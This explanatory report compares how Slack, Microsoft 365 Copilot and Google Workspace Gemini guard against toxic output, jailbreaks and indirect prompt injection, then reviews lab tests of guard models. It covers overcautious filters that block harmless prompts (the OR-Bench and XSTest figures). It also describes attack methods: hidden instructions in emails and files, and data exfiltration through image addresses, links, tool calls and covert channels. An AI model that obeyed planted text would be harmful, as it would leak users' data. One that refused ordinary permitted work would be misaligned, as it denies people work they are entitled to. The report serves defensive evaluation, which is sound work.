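# Guardrails against toxic speech and prompt injection in workplace collaboration software

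## What workplace assistants read and what can go wrong

An organisation's staff use collaboration platforms to exchange messages, email and files and to hold meetings. Slack, Microsoft 365 (which includes Teams and Outlook) and Google Workspace all now contain an assistant, a feature that uses a large language model to answer questions, summarise, draft or act for the user. A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Vendors place guardrails around the model, which are checks or restrictions on what goes into it, what comes out of it or what it can do. Some guardrails are content filters, which sort text by category of harm and block hateful or discriminatory material. Others try to catch attempts to manipulate the model, or to keep private data inside the company when such an attempt succeeds.

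How hard that job is depends on what the assistant reads and on who wrote it.

### How an assistant answers a question

A model's training data does not include last week's budget meeting, so the assistant has to fetch the relevant material each time someone asks. Slack explains in an engineering post that its AI features do this through retrieval-augmented generation. Each request to the model includes all the material the task needs, and the model keeps none of it afterwards. To summarise a channel, Slack sends the model the messages and the instructions together in one prompt. For searches, ranking models first find and sort the most relevant items in the workspace, according to Slack's help pages.

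Microsoft 365 Copilot follows similar steps, which Microsoft describes for administrators. The user types a prompt in an app such as Word. Copilot searches the organisation's emails, chats and documents through an interface called Microsoft Graph, then adds what it finds to the prompt, a step Microsoft calls grounding. Copilot sends this longer prompt to the model and returns the model's reply to the app.

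Microsoft's *What information does Copilot use to answer my prompt?* lists Copilot's sources as emails, files, chats and meetings, customer and business records from Dynamics 365, the public web, and anything the user attaches. Turning off a switch called Work IQ cuts off the work data, but the switch is on by default for people with the add-on licence. Slack's *Privacy Principles* mention uploaded files (including emails), transcripts of recorded clips, and linked documents in Google Drive and SharePoint. Slack's *How we built enterprise search to be secure and private* adds GitHub, where programmers keep their code.

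Slack fetches messages under the requesting member's access rights, and Copilot works within the signed-in user's permissions, so both retrieve only what the user could already open. If an organisation has set its permissions correctly, the assistant will not show a junior employee the board's minutes. But these permissions don't restrict who wrote the text the assistant reads, and most employees can open a good deal of text written by strangers. The assistant can also access everything the user can while it works, and an attacker who gains influence over it can try to use that access.

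### One stream of text

The model receives the user's request and the retrieved material together. *Safeguarding AI against 'jailbreaks' and other prompt attacks*, a Microsoft feature by Ho from December 2024, describes this input as a "single, continuous stream of text." In it, Ken Archer, a Microsoft product manager, says that attacks exploit the models' inability to tell a user's instructions from grounding data.

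Programmers have largely solved an older version of this problem. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers now use parameterised queries, which pass the form's contents to the database so that it can never run them as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C argues that language models offer no equivalent. Unlike a database engine, which processes commands and data differently, a model only predicts the next token from all the tokens so far. He therefore thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully fix prompt injection.

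Developers use hidden markers to label each part of a prompt as coming from the system's designers, the user, or an outside tool or document. They train the model to follow instructions from the first two and to treat the third only as information. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested how far these labels register inside the model. They trained small classifiers, called probes, on the model's internal activations while it processed identical web text under different labels, so that the probes could learn only the effect of the label. Then they took user messages from 200 real conversations and relabelled them as tool output. Across four models, the probes still gave an average probability of 76% to 88% that the messages were user text and at most 20% that they were tool output, so the way the text sounded outweighed its label.

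This affected the models' behaviour. In 1,000 attempts to make a model send a file to an outsider, the planted command succeeded 2% of the time when the probes rated it least like user text and 70% when they rated it most like it. The probed models were of moderate size, between 20 and 120 billion parameters, so the figures may not apply to the largest commercial models.

Models also don't obey everything they read. When Ye and colleagues hid a plain command in a web page, it worked in 0 to 2% of attempts on every model but one, where it worked in 26%. They think models have memorised what common attacks look like, which helps much less against new wording than against familiar wording. *ASIDE* (2025) measures the weakness from a model's behaviour. It places an unrelated instruction first in the command part of a prompt and then in the data part, and checks whether the model carries it out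 only when it is in the command part.

### Toxic content, jailbreaks and planted instructions

Toxic content is text that a given filter defines as hateful, violent, sexual, harassing or discriminatory. An assistant can produce it without an attacker. Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, gave hostile replies soon after its launch in 2023 without anyone trying to provoke them. At work, an assistant might repeat a colleague's slur when summarising a heated channel. The harm falls on the person the text is about, or on whoever has to read it. Some harmful replies are harder to classify because they contain no offensive words but can still damage someone's career. The German works council at Microsoft, a body that represents employees, objected that Copilot's replies could pass for evaluations of individual workers, or draw conclusions about them without supporting data.

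In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines a jailbreak as a direct attack intended to bypass restrictions on a model's output. For example, an employee might persuade the assistant to break its rules and draft a degrading message about a co-worker, harming both the co-worker and the employer.

In indirect prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in material the assistant will read. Suppose a supplier's email contains hidden instructions for the assistant to look up confidential prices and send them out. An employee asks for a summary of the morning's mail, and the assistant also follows the hidden instructions. NIST notes that the user is often the victim of this kind of attack.

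A filter for toxic content may not catch a planted instruction, because a request to find a document and pass it on can be polite. Watching the user for bad intentions will not help either. The categories overlap, since a planted instruction can use jailbreak techniques or make the assistant produce abuse, but Ho considers indirect attacks the greater risk because they can give outsiders access to privileged information.

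In February 2023, Greshake, Endres and colleagues introduced the concept of indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*, about five months after the broader term "prompt injection" appeared. They argued that retrieval blurs the line between data and instructions, and demonstrated attacks on Bing Chat and on test applications built on GPT-4.

OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, ranked prompt injection first in its 2025 list of risks to language-model applications. It stayed first in the August 2026 edition, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that a ranking by recorded incidents alone would have left it out of the top ten. OWASP says the count is low because security teams work hard to stop these attacks, so fewer reach public databases. That may be right, but the count would also be low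 if attackers had made few attempts.

### Who can plant text, and how data gets out

Outsiders who send email have the easiest way to put text in front of an assistant, because they need only an address. Someone who shares a file can do the same through the document, and Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) adds calendar invitations. Nassi, Cohen and Yair studied all three routes in assistants built on Google's Gemini models. Slack's access rules imply two more. The assistant may use whatever a member can read, which can include text posted by a colleague in a public channel or by a guest from another company in any channel the guest shares with that member.

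The victim may never notice the text, which can be white on a white background or made of non-printing characters, though Microsoft points out in a July 2025 article on its defences that a plain text file will do. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, warns that an attack may be possible without any direct input from the user. Security researchers call an attack zero-click if the victim does not have to open the malicious item or click anything in it.

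Getting an instruction into the prompt is only half of a theft. Data exfiltration, the unauthorised transfer of private data to someone outside its permitted audience, also needs an exit route. Microsoft's article describes four:

- Images: the reply contains a picture whose web address includes the private data, and the user's browser sends that address to the attacker's server when it loads the picture, without a click.
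- Clickable links: the address of a link carries the data in the same way, but the user has to click.
- Tool calls: an assistant that can write to outside services, such as a public code repository, can send the data there directly.
- Covert channels: the attacker learns something from a side effect, for example a single yes-or-no fact from whether the assistant used a certain tool.

A defender can therefore try to detect malicious instructions as they enter or block the routes by which data could leave. Blocking those routes does not prevent other harms, since a manipulated assistant may also send colleagues phishing links from the user's account, run commands, or give a false summary. Microsoft counts an injection as a vulnerability only when it has a security impact of this sort, so a model can follow planted text without Microsoft recording a vulnerability.

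### Measuring errors and attacks

Many filters score each item and flag those that score above a threshold. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the filter flags, and the false negative rate is the share of harmful items that it misses. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful items but also interrupts more ordinary work.

When attacks are rare, even a filter with a low false positive rate can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a company's assistant reads 100,000 harmless items a day and 10 with planted instructions. A filter with a 1% false positive rate and a 10% false negative rate would flag about 1,000 harmless items and 9 malicious ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real. It would also miss one malicious item.

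The attack success rate is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal in a given test. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows why two of these rates often cannot be compared. Some testers count every attempt separately, while others count a goal as reached if any one of several attempts succeeds. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, the first method would give an expected rate of 5%, while the second, with 20 attempts per goal, would give about 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰).

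Someone, or some program, also has to judge whether each attack worked. If *a* is the true success rate, *t* the share of real successes the judge recognises and *f* the share of failures it mistakes for successes, the expected measured rate is

*a* × *t* + (1 − *a*) × *f*.

Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems on which attacks succeed 50% of the time. The judge is right 80% of the time on both. On the first system, it correctly flags 76% of successful attacks (*t* = 0.76) and wrongly flags 16% of failed ones (*f* = 0.16), which gives a measured success rate of 46%. On the second, *t* is 0.90 and *f* is 0.30, which gives a measured rate of 60%. A buyer comparing the measured rates would wrongly conclude that the first system is safer.

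### Kinds of evidence

Vendor documentation can establish which protections a product has and what they are meant to do, but not how well they work. Laboratory tests measure error rates on a fixed set of examples. Those rates apply to a company's real traffic only to the extent that the examples resemble it, and NIST cautions that evaluations may underestimate what attackers with more time, resources or luck could do. Tests with adaptive attacks, in which the attacker revises the attack in response to the particular defence, come closer to representing such attackers. They can prove that a defence can be bypassed but not that it is secure, since there may be a way through that the testers did not find with the effort they spent.

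Case reports of leaks in deployed products prove that a complete attack, from planting the text to getting the data out, worked on a particular date. They cannot be used to estimate how often such attacks succeed, because researchers publish the ones that do. Monitoring live use can show what attackers attempt, but only when someone detects the attempt.

Most filters are probabilistic defences, which make a successful attack less likely but do not rule it out. A deterministic defence rules out a specified outcome by design, whatever the model outputs. Formal analysis can prove this for every attack that fits the proof's assumptions, including attacks nobody has invented yet. Engineers still have to check whether a real product meets those assumptions.

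## Vendor documentation: the protections in Slack, Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace

Slack, Microsoft and Google all describe their guardrails as layers, in the hope that an attack that gets past one will fail at the next. They are easiest to compare by following a single request. For example, a purchasing manager might ask the assistant to summarise the week's correspondence with a supplier, including a message that the supplier sent with planted instructions. The assistant fetches the correspondence, and a filter may examine the manager's question, the fetched text or both. The model then receives the question and the correspondence in one prompt, and the platform may check its reply before showing it. If the manager also wants a follow-up email, the platform may run another check before the assistant sends it.

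### What the assistant can fetch

Copilot can access only what the user has permission to see, and Microsoft relies on this to limit the damage if an attacker manipulates Copilot. How well that works depends on how much the user can access. A purchasing manager may have access to one department's contracts, while a chief executive may have access to almost everything.

Many companies also give people more access than they need. Slack, in *Securing the Agentic Enterprise* (2025), describes organisations that granted broad access to files and hoped nobody would find the sensitive ones. An assistant that searches everything at once makes those files easier to find. Slack therefore checks permissions at the time of each request, so if an administrator removes someone's access to a document, the change applies to that person's next query. The check helps only if someone notices that access is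 too broad and removes it.

Administrators can also keep material away from the assistant while leaving it open to staff. According to Slack's *Restrict AI access to certain channels, canvases, and lists*, people with the right permission in Enterprise organisations can bar AI from using a channel, a list or a canvas, which is a shared document inside Slack. In Microsoft 365, administrators use Purview, Microsoft's data-governance tools, to label files by sensitivity. Microsoft explains that a Purview policy can stop Copilot from summarising files with a given label. Copilot also copies the labels of its source files onto the replies and files it generates. Both Microsoft protections work only if the source file has been labelled, and Microsoft offers a separate tool that finds unlabelled files Copilot has used.

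By July 2026 Microsoft was also previewing two protections for email, the easiest route for an outsider to inject a prompt. In the first, Defender for Office 365, Microsoft's email security product, checks incoming messages for prompt injection and quarantines those it identifies with high confidence before they are delivered (Microsoft, 2026). The check is on by default, but only for customers with the more expensive Plan 2 or E5 licences. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Defender for Office 365 Blocks Prompt Injections* (2026) gave early September as the planned date for general release. It also recommends buying the licence for every shared mailbox that receives outside email, such as one for customer enquiries, because Copilot can read a shared mailbox if the user has access to it.

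The second protection filters messages by where they came from, regardless of their content. An administrator can create a Purview rule that stops Copilot from using any email sent from outside the organisation's domains. Office 365 for IT Pros' *DLP Prevents Microsoft 365 Copilot from Processing External Email* (2026) describes a simple test in which a message from Google about payments stayed in the inbox, but Copilot could no longer find it. The rule also applies to messages that arrived before the administrator created it, so users may suddenly get different answers to the same question.

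The Defender check can miss an attack because it has to recognise one to stop it. The Purview rule applies to all external email, so new wording won't get a message past it. But it doesn't protect against text planted in a shared file or in an email from a colleague's hijacked account. It would also make the purchasing manager's request impossible, since everything the supplier sent is external email. Messages from sister companies also count as external if those companies run their own Microsoft 365 systems. Office 365 for IT Pros suggests applying the rule only to likely targets such as executives. The rule is off by default, according to Topedia's *Restrict processing of external emails in Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat*, which gives February 2027 as the general release date.

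### Checks on the question and the fetched text

According to Slack's *AI Principles*, the platform's content safety filters analyse queries in real time, before harmful ones reach Slackbot (Slack's assistant) or the feature that answers searches. The filters check for prompt injection and jailbreaks, hate speech, violence, misconduct, self-harm, extremism, illegal substances and "workplace risks", by which Slack means discrimination and targeted judgments of people. The response can vary with the classifier's confidence.

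In its Slack AI Guardrails guide the company names four features that these filters cover:

- Slackbot
- search answers
- the creation of canvases
- the creation of workflows, which are automated sequences of tasks

In each of these features, the user writes a request in free text. Slack has other AI features that send other people's words to a model, including conversation summaries, recaps, translations and notes on huddles, which are Slack's live calls. Slack confirms that its summaries and translations use messages, files and transcripts. Someone who requests a channel summary from a menu writes no question, so a filter on questions would have nothing to check. Slack's other guardrails still apply, because they cover all its native features.

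When a purchasing manager asks an innocent question, a filter that reads only the question will miss malicious instructions in a supplier's message. Google's classifiers look for such instructions in the emails and files that Gemini draws on for an answer. Google trained the classifiers on a catalogue of attacks that it built up partly with outside researchers. Gemini leaves out any items that contain malicious instructions and answers from the rest, or blocks the reply if every item contains them. Google was still rolling out these classifiers in June 2025.

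Google warns on a help page for users that Gemini may not summarise a batch of emails if one of them is malicious. This is cautious, but it might let an outsider deny someone a summary just by sending a suspicious email.

Nakibly (2025), in *How Microsoft Defender helps security teams detect prompt injection attacks*, explains that Microsoft's Copilot blocks a user's prompt if it detects an attack there, and ignores instructions it detects in retrieved data. Microsoft calls the second kind of attack a cross-prompt injection attack. Since October 2025, security teams with the right Defender product have been able to see both kinds in their logs, so they can notice a user who keeps rewording a blocked prompt or find the file that contained the instructions. For attacks in retrieved data, Nakibly mentions only SharePoint files as a logged source, so an attack planted in an email may not be logged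 the same way.

Microsoft also has a Purview rule in preview that it says blocks prompts containing sensitive types of information, such as social security numbers. The rule protects against careless employees more than against attackers.

Slack doesn't describe any scan of retrieved messages in its guardrail guide, its *AI Principles*, its security FAQ or its posts of December 2025 and June 2026. In the June post, it writes that its filters block "malicious or harmful inputs". That could include retrieved messages, since they are also inputs to the model, but in the FAQ Slack ties the filters to features that rely on "user-generated inputs", and elsewhere it refers to queries. Slack may run a scan that it hasn't publicised, but the only defences it documents against the supplier's instructions are how it writes the prompt and how it handles the reply.

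### Turning the filters off

A filter that refuses to summarise offensive messages hinders people who have to work with them, such as a lawyer reviewing a harassment complaint. Slack and Microsoft both let customers relax their filters, but they divide the protections differently.

Slack's administrators choose one of three settings:

- Default is meant to block prompt attacks, violent language, hate speech, sexual content and other illegal activity.
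- Maximum adds a block on profiling particular employees, for instance by performance or by protected characteristics such as race or religion.
- None switches off the content safety filters and leaves the other guardrails in place.

Slack illustrates its guardrails with the example of a member who asks Slackbot to name their most unproductive coworker. Slackbot replies that it can't answer and may suggest a different question. The request contains no abusive language, so a filter for hate speech alone would not stop it. The harm resembles the one that worried Microsoft's German works council.

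It isn't clear which setting produces this refusal. A request to judge a colleague's performance sounds like something only the Maximum setting would block, yet Slack presents the refusal as ordinary behaviour. The safety instructions in the prompt or the model's training might cause it. An employer relying on this refusal can test the question at the setting the company uses.

Microsoft's equivalent is a switch called harmful content protection. It covers sexual material, violence, hate speech, self-harm and what Microsoft calls fairness concerns. Once an administrator has given a group access to the switch, such as investigators or legal reviewers, its members can turn the protection off for the rest of a conversation. The next conversation starts with it on. In its instructions for administrators, Microsoft lists protections that nobody can disable, including the defence against prompt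 injection.

The two Microsoft pages are inconsistent about agents, which are assistants that carry out tasks in several steps. According to the support page for users, the switch works in Copilot Chat and in Microsoft's agents. According to the administrators' page, the default filters stay on for agents even when a user turns the protection off in Copilot Chat.

Administrators who find Slack's Default setting too strict can loosen it only by choosing None, which removes the filter for prompt attacks along with the one for hate speech. Slack gives blocked policy questions and blocked searches for security information as reasons to change the setting. The change applies to the whole workspace or organisation. By contrast, Microsoft lets an investigator read a batch of abusive messages while the injection defence keeps running, without changing anyone else's filters.

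Choosing None would probably weaken protection against jailbreaks by the company's own staff more than protection against planted instructions. If Slack's filters read only what users type, they would not have caught the supplier's message anyway.

### Inside the prompt

All three companies also try to steer the model with the text they place around the user's request. Slack lists "explicit safety instructions" and "context engineering" among its guardrails. It says context engineering is meant to reduce the risk of prompt injection, but doesn't explain what it involves. Slack's parent company, Salesforce, does explain it for another product, Agentforce, where it puts retrieved data between markers and tells the model never to treat anything between them as an instruction. Slack may do the same, but Salesforce's explanation doesn't cover Slack.

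Microsoft gives Copilot standing instructions of this sort and has developed a technique called Spotlighting, which makes outside text look different from the user's. The system can mark where the outside text begins and ends, insert a special character between its words, or encode all of it. Google's version, called security thought reinforcement, surrounds the outside text with reminders to carry out the user's task and ignore any instructions in that text.

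These methods work only if the model follows the markers and reminders, and Ye and colleagues found that the way a text sounds can outweigh its label. Google also trains Gemini on examples of attacks so that the model gets better at ignoring them. For privacy reasons, Slack uses off-the-shelf models and doesn't fine-tune them on customers' data, according to its description of how it built its AI features. It therefore has to rely largely on its model suppliers for training against attacks, and it lists their protections among its safeguards.

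Slack runs those models inside its own cloud environment, without outbound network access, mainly to prevent the companies that made them from inspecting or keeping customers' data. This should also prevent the models from contacting an attacker's server directly, but it doesn't block the image and link routes, where the user's own device sends the request. Slackbot, the software around the model, does connect to outside servers when a customer adds other apps to it.

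### Checks on the reply

Suppose the supplier's instructions have worked and the model's reply includes an image address with confidential prices in it. Gemini never displays images hosted elsewhere, regardless of whether the address is malicious, so the prices can't leak this way.

Links are harder to handle because users often want them. Google checks them with Safe Browsing, its service for spotting dangerous websites, and replaces a bad one with the words "suspicious link removed". An attacker could get around this by using a site that Safe Browsing hasn't yet identified as dangerous. When one of Gemini's defences stops an attack, Gemini shows the user a notice with a link to a help page.

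Microsoft blocked the image route in response to a report from security researcher Johann Rehberger. It took similar steps against other routes, including what it calls "certain untrusted links". That wording doesn't specify which links still get through. Microsoft describes these measures as deterministic. Copilot's content filters also check both the user's prompt and the reply for hateful or violent text.

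Slack filters web addresses and validates the format of the output. It gives phishing as the reason for filtering addresses and doesn't mention links that carry private data out. Whether a phishing filter would remove such a link depends on whether it checks the site's reputation or the contents of the address. Slack also lists content thresholds, which are meant to prevent hallucinations (false statements that the model makes up) and have little to do with abuse or data theft.

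Slack also says it may modify or block a generated reply that fails a safety check. This suggests some screening of replies for harmful content, though the detailed descriptions of the filters cover only queries.

### Before the assistant acts

An assistant that can send email or delete files needs another kind of check, because it may do harm before anyone reads its reply. Microsoft requires the user to start or approve privileged actions and any action that could alter content or send it out. In Outlook, for example, Copilot can draft the purchasing manager's follow-up email, but the manager has to approve the text and press send.

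Google's Gemini asks users to confirm risky operations. If told to delete all of Saturday's events, it first lists the events it has found and waits for the user to agree. Gavish added in April 2026 that a central policy engine governs these confirmations, along with rules on web addresses, basic tool calls and tool chaining. Gavish doesn't define tool chaining, but such rules presumably limit which tools the assistant may use one after another. For example, a rule could stop it from sending an email immediately after reading a private file. Engineers can change these rules through configuration, which is faster than retraining a model when a new attack appears.

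Gavish classifies user confirmation as a deterministic defence. The system can guarantee that a confirmation box appears, but not that a busy person will read it or notice that an innocent-looking action serves someone else.

Slack has published conflicting accounts of when Slackbot needs the user's approval to use another app. Slackbot connects to other apps through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking assistants to outside tools and data. In June 2026, Slack (2026) wrote that the first release would activate only tools that read data, and that tools that write or delete it would need the user's confirmation every time. On a help page, Slack says Slackbot can use all of a connected app's tools by default, under a setting called "Always allow", which users can change to "Needs approval" or "Blocked". In its developer documentation, Slack says the user must authorise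 each call to a third-party tool, whether it reads or writes, but can choose to allow all future calls at once.

These accounts may describe different stages of the product. The difference matters in the purchasing manager's case because, if a writing tool is set to "Always allow", planted instructions could make Slackbot use it before the manager sees anything. An administrator would have to check the company's workspace settings to find out.

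### The three platforms compared

The table follows the same order as the request. Its last two rows cover the settings for toxic content.

| | Slack | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Gemini in Google Workspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on material | Member's permissions; AI can be barred from chosen channels, canvases and lists | User's permissions; sensitivity labels; optional block on external email | Gmail's general filters for spam, phishing and malware |
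| User's question | Content safety filters in four features | Injection classifier; harmful-content filters | Detection of malicious prompts, with little detail |
| Retrieved text | No scan described | Injection classifier; Defender check on incoming email | Classifiers for emails and files |
| Inside the prompt | Safety instructions; context engineering | Safety instructions; Spotlighting | Security reminders; model trained on attacks |
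| Reply | Web address filtering; format validation | Harmful-content filters; blocks on images and certain links that could leak data | No external images; suspicious links removed |
| Actions | Tool approval, with conflicting accounts of the default | User starts or approves sensitive actions | User confirmation; rules on tool use |
| Toxic-content setting | Maximum, Default or None | Chosen users can switch protection off for one conversation | Not covered in the documents on injection |
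| Injection defence with the toxic-content filter off | Prompt-attack filter off; other guardrails on | On | Not covered in the documents on injection |

Google's column is based on documents the company wrote to explain its defences against prompt injection, so the gaps in the last two rows don't mean that Gemini lacks a hate speech filter.

### Agents from other companies

The table covers only features that the platforms' makers built. Many workplaces also connect assistants and apps from other companies, and not all of the protections apply to these.

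Slack's guardrails still apply when Slackbot calls another app through MCP. Slackbot makes each call as the user who asked, so the other app can enforce that user's permissions. Slack concludes that MCP "isn't a new security surface", which is fair for logins and permissions. But if a company connects its customer complaints system, Slackbot will read text that customers wrote and may gain tools for changing records, both of which are useful to an attacker.

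Administrators' control over these connections depends on the company's Slack plan. On Enterprise Grid and Enterprise+, they can decide who may use each tool, for example by letting everyone search an app but only a few people change anything in it. The Pro, Business+ and Enterprise Select plans don't offer this control. According to Slack's help page, every MCP server in an Enterprise organisation is off until an administrator approves it, but members of other workspaces can install apps themselves unless the workspace requires approval. Slack's June post, however, describes every MCP server as off until an administrator approves it.

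Outside assistants such as Claude and Perplexity can also connect to Slack through its own MCP server to search messages, read channels and post on a user's behalf. Slack checks the user's permissions on every request, logs what the assistant accessed and lets administrators limit its tools. However, the messages then go to a model that Slack doesn't run. Slack doesn't claim that its content filters or prompt instructions protect that model, and it notes in its MCP guide that these assistants count as non-Salesforce applications under its parent company's services agreement. If the supplier's planted text reaches such an assistant through a Slack channel, the company has to rely on the assistant's maker to catch it.

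Ussery (2026), in *The foundation of delight is trust*, advises developers who build their own Slack agents to give them guardrails, request as few permissions as possible, and ask for human confirmation before any action with real-world effects, such as sending an email. Apps in Slack's Marketplace go through a security review. Slack acknowledges that it can't vouch for how apps distributed elsewhere handle data, and it urges administrators to require approval for every new app.

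The same post suggests that companies sort permissions by risk, and places permission to post messages in the lowest-risk group, which they would always allow. That makes sense for an ordinary app that posts reminders, but it is riskier for an agent that reads strangers' text, because an attacker who manipulates the agent could use that permission to send phishing links to the whole channel.

Microsoft says its rule against external email also covers agents that customers build in Copilot Studio and publish to Microsoft 365 Copilot, and that administrators can switch off plugins and connectors that bring in outside data. It sells its injection detector, Prompt Shields, as a service for software that runs elsewhere. The detector only reports an attack, so the developer has to program the application to block the prompt or respond in some other way.

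Google's documents cover Gemini in Workspace and the separate Gemini app but not agents from other companies, so a customer can't assume that Google's classifiers screen what those agents read.

### Missing error rates

None of these documents gives a detection rate or a false positive rate for a filter against planted instructions or toxic content. Slack claims that its filters work "with high accuracy" but gives no figure. Google reports that Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, but a polite email with hidden instructions for an assistant may not resemble any of these. Gavish reports a 75% increase in the production of synthetic attack examples, which Google uses to train and test its defences, but this doesn't measure how many attacks get through. Gavish also describes how Google tests its products with and without each defence, but doesn't publish the results.

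Microsoft hired an outside firm, Casaba Security, to test nine versions of Copilot across its products, and says it fixed the problems the firm found. Customers can download the assessment. Finding and fixing flaws is useful, but it doesn't measure how often a classifier misses an attack.

Without error rates, a customer can't estimate how many false alarms a filter will raise or how many attacks it will miss. Slack clearly expects some false alarms, since it offers looser settings for companies whose legitimate questions get blocked. But an administrator choosing between Default and None has no figures for the harm either setting would do.

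Vendors' claims about their designs are easier to check when they are specific. Google states that Gemini doesn't display external images, which a single external image in one of Gemini's replies would disprove. Slack says context engineering reduces the risk of prompt injection, but a reduced risk still allows some attacks, so no single successful attack could disprove the claim.

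## Laboratory tests of toxic-content filters

Without error rates from the vendors, the closest substitute is research on similar filters that outsiders can run. Much of it covers guard models, which are language models trained to classify text as safe or unsafe, and some covers paid moderation services. These tests show what kinds of mistakes such filters make and how widely their error rates vary, but not how often Slackbot, Copilot or Gemini makes those mistakes.

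### How a filter reaches a decision

Developers train a filter on examples that people or other models have labelled harmful or harmless, and the filter then scores new text. In *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) paired harmful examples with harmless ones on the same subject where they could, such as fascism and the history of fascism. This let them measure, within a single topic, how often a filter missed harmful text and how often it flagged harmless text.

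Their model also reads a written policy along with each message. The policy describes each category of harm in a few words and exempts neutral legal, medical, educational and news text unless it helps someone cause harm. The model gives the word "unsafe" a score *u* and the word "safe" a score *s*, then converts them into a probability that the message is unsafe:

*P*(unsafe) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(*s* − *u*)).

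If the probability is above the threshold of 0.5, the model labels the message unsafe.

Commercial services usually return a separate score for each category, such as threats or sexual content. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) explains that the customer chooses the threshold and what happens to text that scores above it. The software might delete the text, attach a warning or hold it for a person to review. *SafeGPT* (Desai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a workplace system that blocks high-risk requests, asks the user to confirm medium-risk ones and replaces low-risk details with placeholders. The system also rephrases biased replies.

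The choice of threshold can matter as much as the quality of the scores. In 2024, Hartmann and colleagues sent about five million queries to five commercial services. One test used ToxiGen, a partly machine-written collection of statements about minority groups in which the hateful ones rarely contain slurs. Perspective API, from Google's sister company Jigsaw, wrongly flagged only 1.2% of the harmless statements but missed 75.4% of the hateful ones. Still, it would score a random hateful statement higher than a random harmless one about 83% of the time. A lower threshold would have caught more hateful statements.

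Some filters have a middle label for borderline text. Qwen3Guard, a family of guard models from Alibaba, sorts text into safe, controversial and unsafe. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) tested its smallest version on harmless statements that resemble hate speech. In ten of eleven languages, it labelled 40% to 50% of them unsafe. When "controversial" also counted as a flag, the share rose to between 78% and 85%. Two companies using the same model could therefore get very different numbers of false alarms, depending on how they treat the middle label.

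### Checking requests and replies

A request filter can stop a harmful question before the assistant answers, but it has to predict what the answer would contain. A response filter checks the answer itself, so it can also catch a summary that repeats a colleague's slur. If the assistant has already refused a harmful request, the response filter may have nothing left to block.

*Safe responses matter* (2026) presents a filter meant to reduce unnecessary refusals in models that handle both text and images. The filter uses the model's internal activations to decide whether to release the reply, so an alarming request doesn't automatically lead to a block.

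In *TRACE*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared 18 existing guard models on requests, replies and the reasoning that some models write before replying. They collected 1,993 requests in English and Chinese, 57% of them harmful. Four language models, two of them altered to suppress refusals, answered the requests, producing 5,000 usable sets of request, reasoning and reply. Three other language models labelled each part by majority vote, and people reviewed cases where the labelling models gave no verifiable evidence.

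The researchers scored the guards with F1, which combines the share of harmful items a guard catches with the share of its flags that are correct. A perfect guard scores 100. The guards averaged 75.8 on requests, 70.5 on replies and 66.3 on reasoning.

PolyGuard-8B was the best filter for requests, missing 9.6% of harmful ones and wrongly flagging 9.1% of harmless ones. YuFeng-XGuard-8B had the best balance on replies, missing 10.6% of harmful ones and wrongly flagging 14.8% of harmless ones. Google's ShieldGemma models and Meta's Llama Guard 2 blocked far too much harmless text, while Llama Guard 4 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard had considerably higher miss rates than false positive rates.

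These rankings may favour some models. The harmful requests came from a collection called S-Eval and the harmless ones from real conversations in WildChat, so a guard could raise its score by detecting differences in style. Several of S-Eval's creators also worked on YuFeng-XGuard. In a separate comparison of 15 guards by Oblakov and colleagues, both YuFeng models caught 95% of S-Eval's disguised attacks. No other model caught more than 68%, except the researchers' own, which caught 80% but had training data that overlapped with the test. YuFeng's good results in *TRACE* may therefore partly reflect familiarity with S-Eval.

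Guard models can detect harmful requests without correctly identifying the type of harm. PolyGuard-8B scored 91 for detecting harmful requests but only 17 for naming their category, and the best model at naming categories scored 62. Accurate categories matter to a company that wants to block harassment but let its security staff discuss cyberattacks.

### Harmless text that sounds harmful

XSTest is a benchmark for catching filters that react to alarming words. It contains 250 harmless and 200 harmful prompts, according to *Safety for Whom?* (2026). The harmless ones include questions about how to "kill a process" (stop a computer program). *CourtGuard* (2026) explains that the benchmark pairs such prompts with harmful counterparts.

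Developers often report good XSTest results for their own models. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) reports that its model wrongly flagged 4.0% of the harmless prompts and missed 4.5% of the harmful ones. *IndicGuard* (2026) reports no false refusals for its own model, which would also be true of a filter that let everything through, but the model handled only 59% of the harmful prompts correctly.

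OR-Bench is harder, especially its subset of the thousand most difficult harmless prompts. In *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026) tested two guards of their own, both called Polyglot, against four public ones on OR-Bench and PHTest, another set of harmless prompts that sound harmful. The last column gives each guard's average F1 across seven English benchmarks of requests.

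| Guard model | Hard OR-Bench prompts wrongly flagged | PHTest prompts wrongly flagged | F1 on English requests |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Polyglot, larger (authors' own) | 7.2% | 9.8% | 88.9 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 10.6% | 6.8% | 75.8 |
| Polyglot, smaller (authors' own) | 14.9% | 20.0% | 88.0 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 72.7% | 29.2% | 88.1 |
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 82.2% | 23.8% | 89.9 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 90.5% | 17.8% | 86.3 |

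Qwen3Guard 4B has the best result in the last column, but it also blocked more than four-fifths of the hardest harmless prompts. The spread in OR-Bench results may partly reflect different definitions of harm, since these prompts are borderline.

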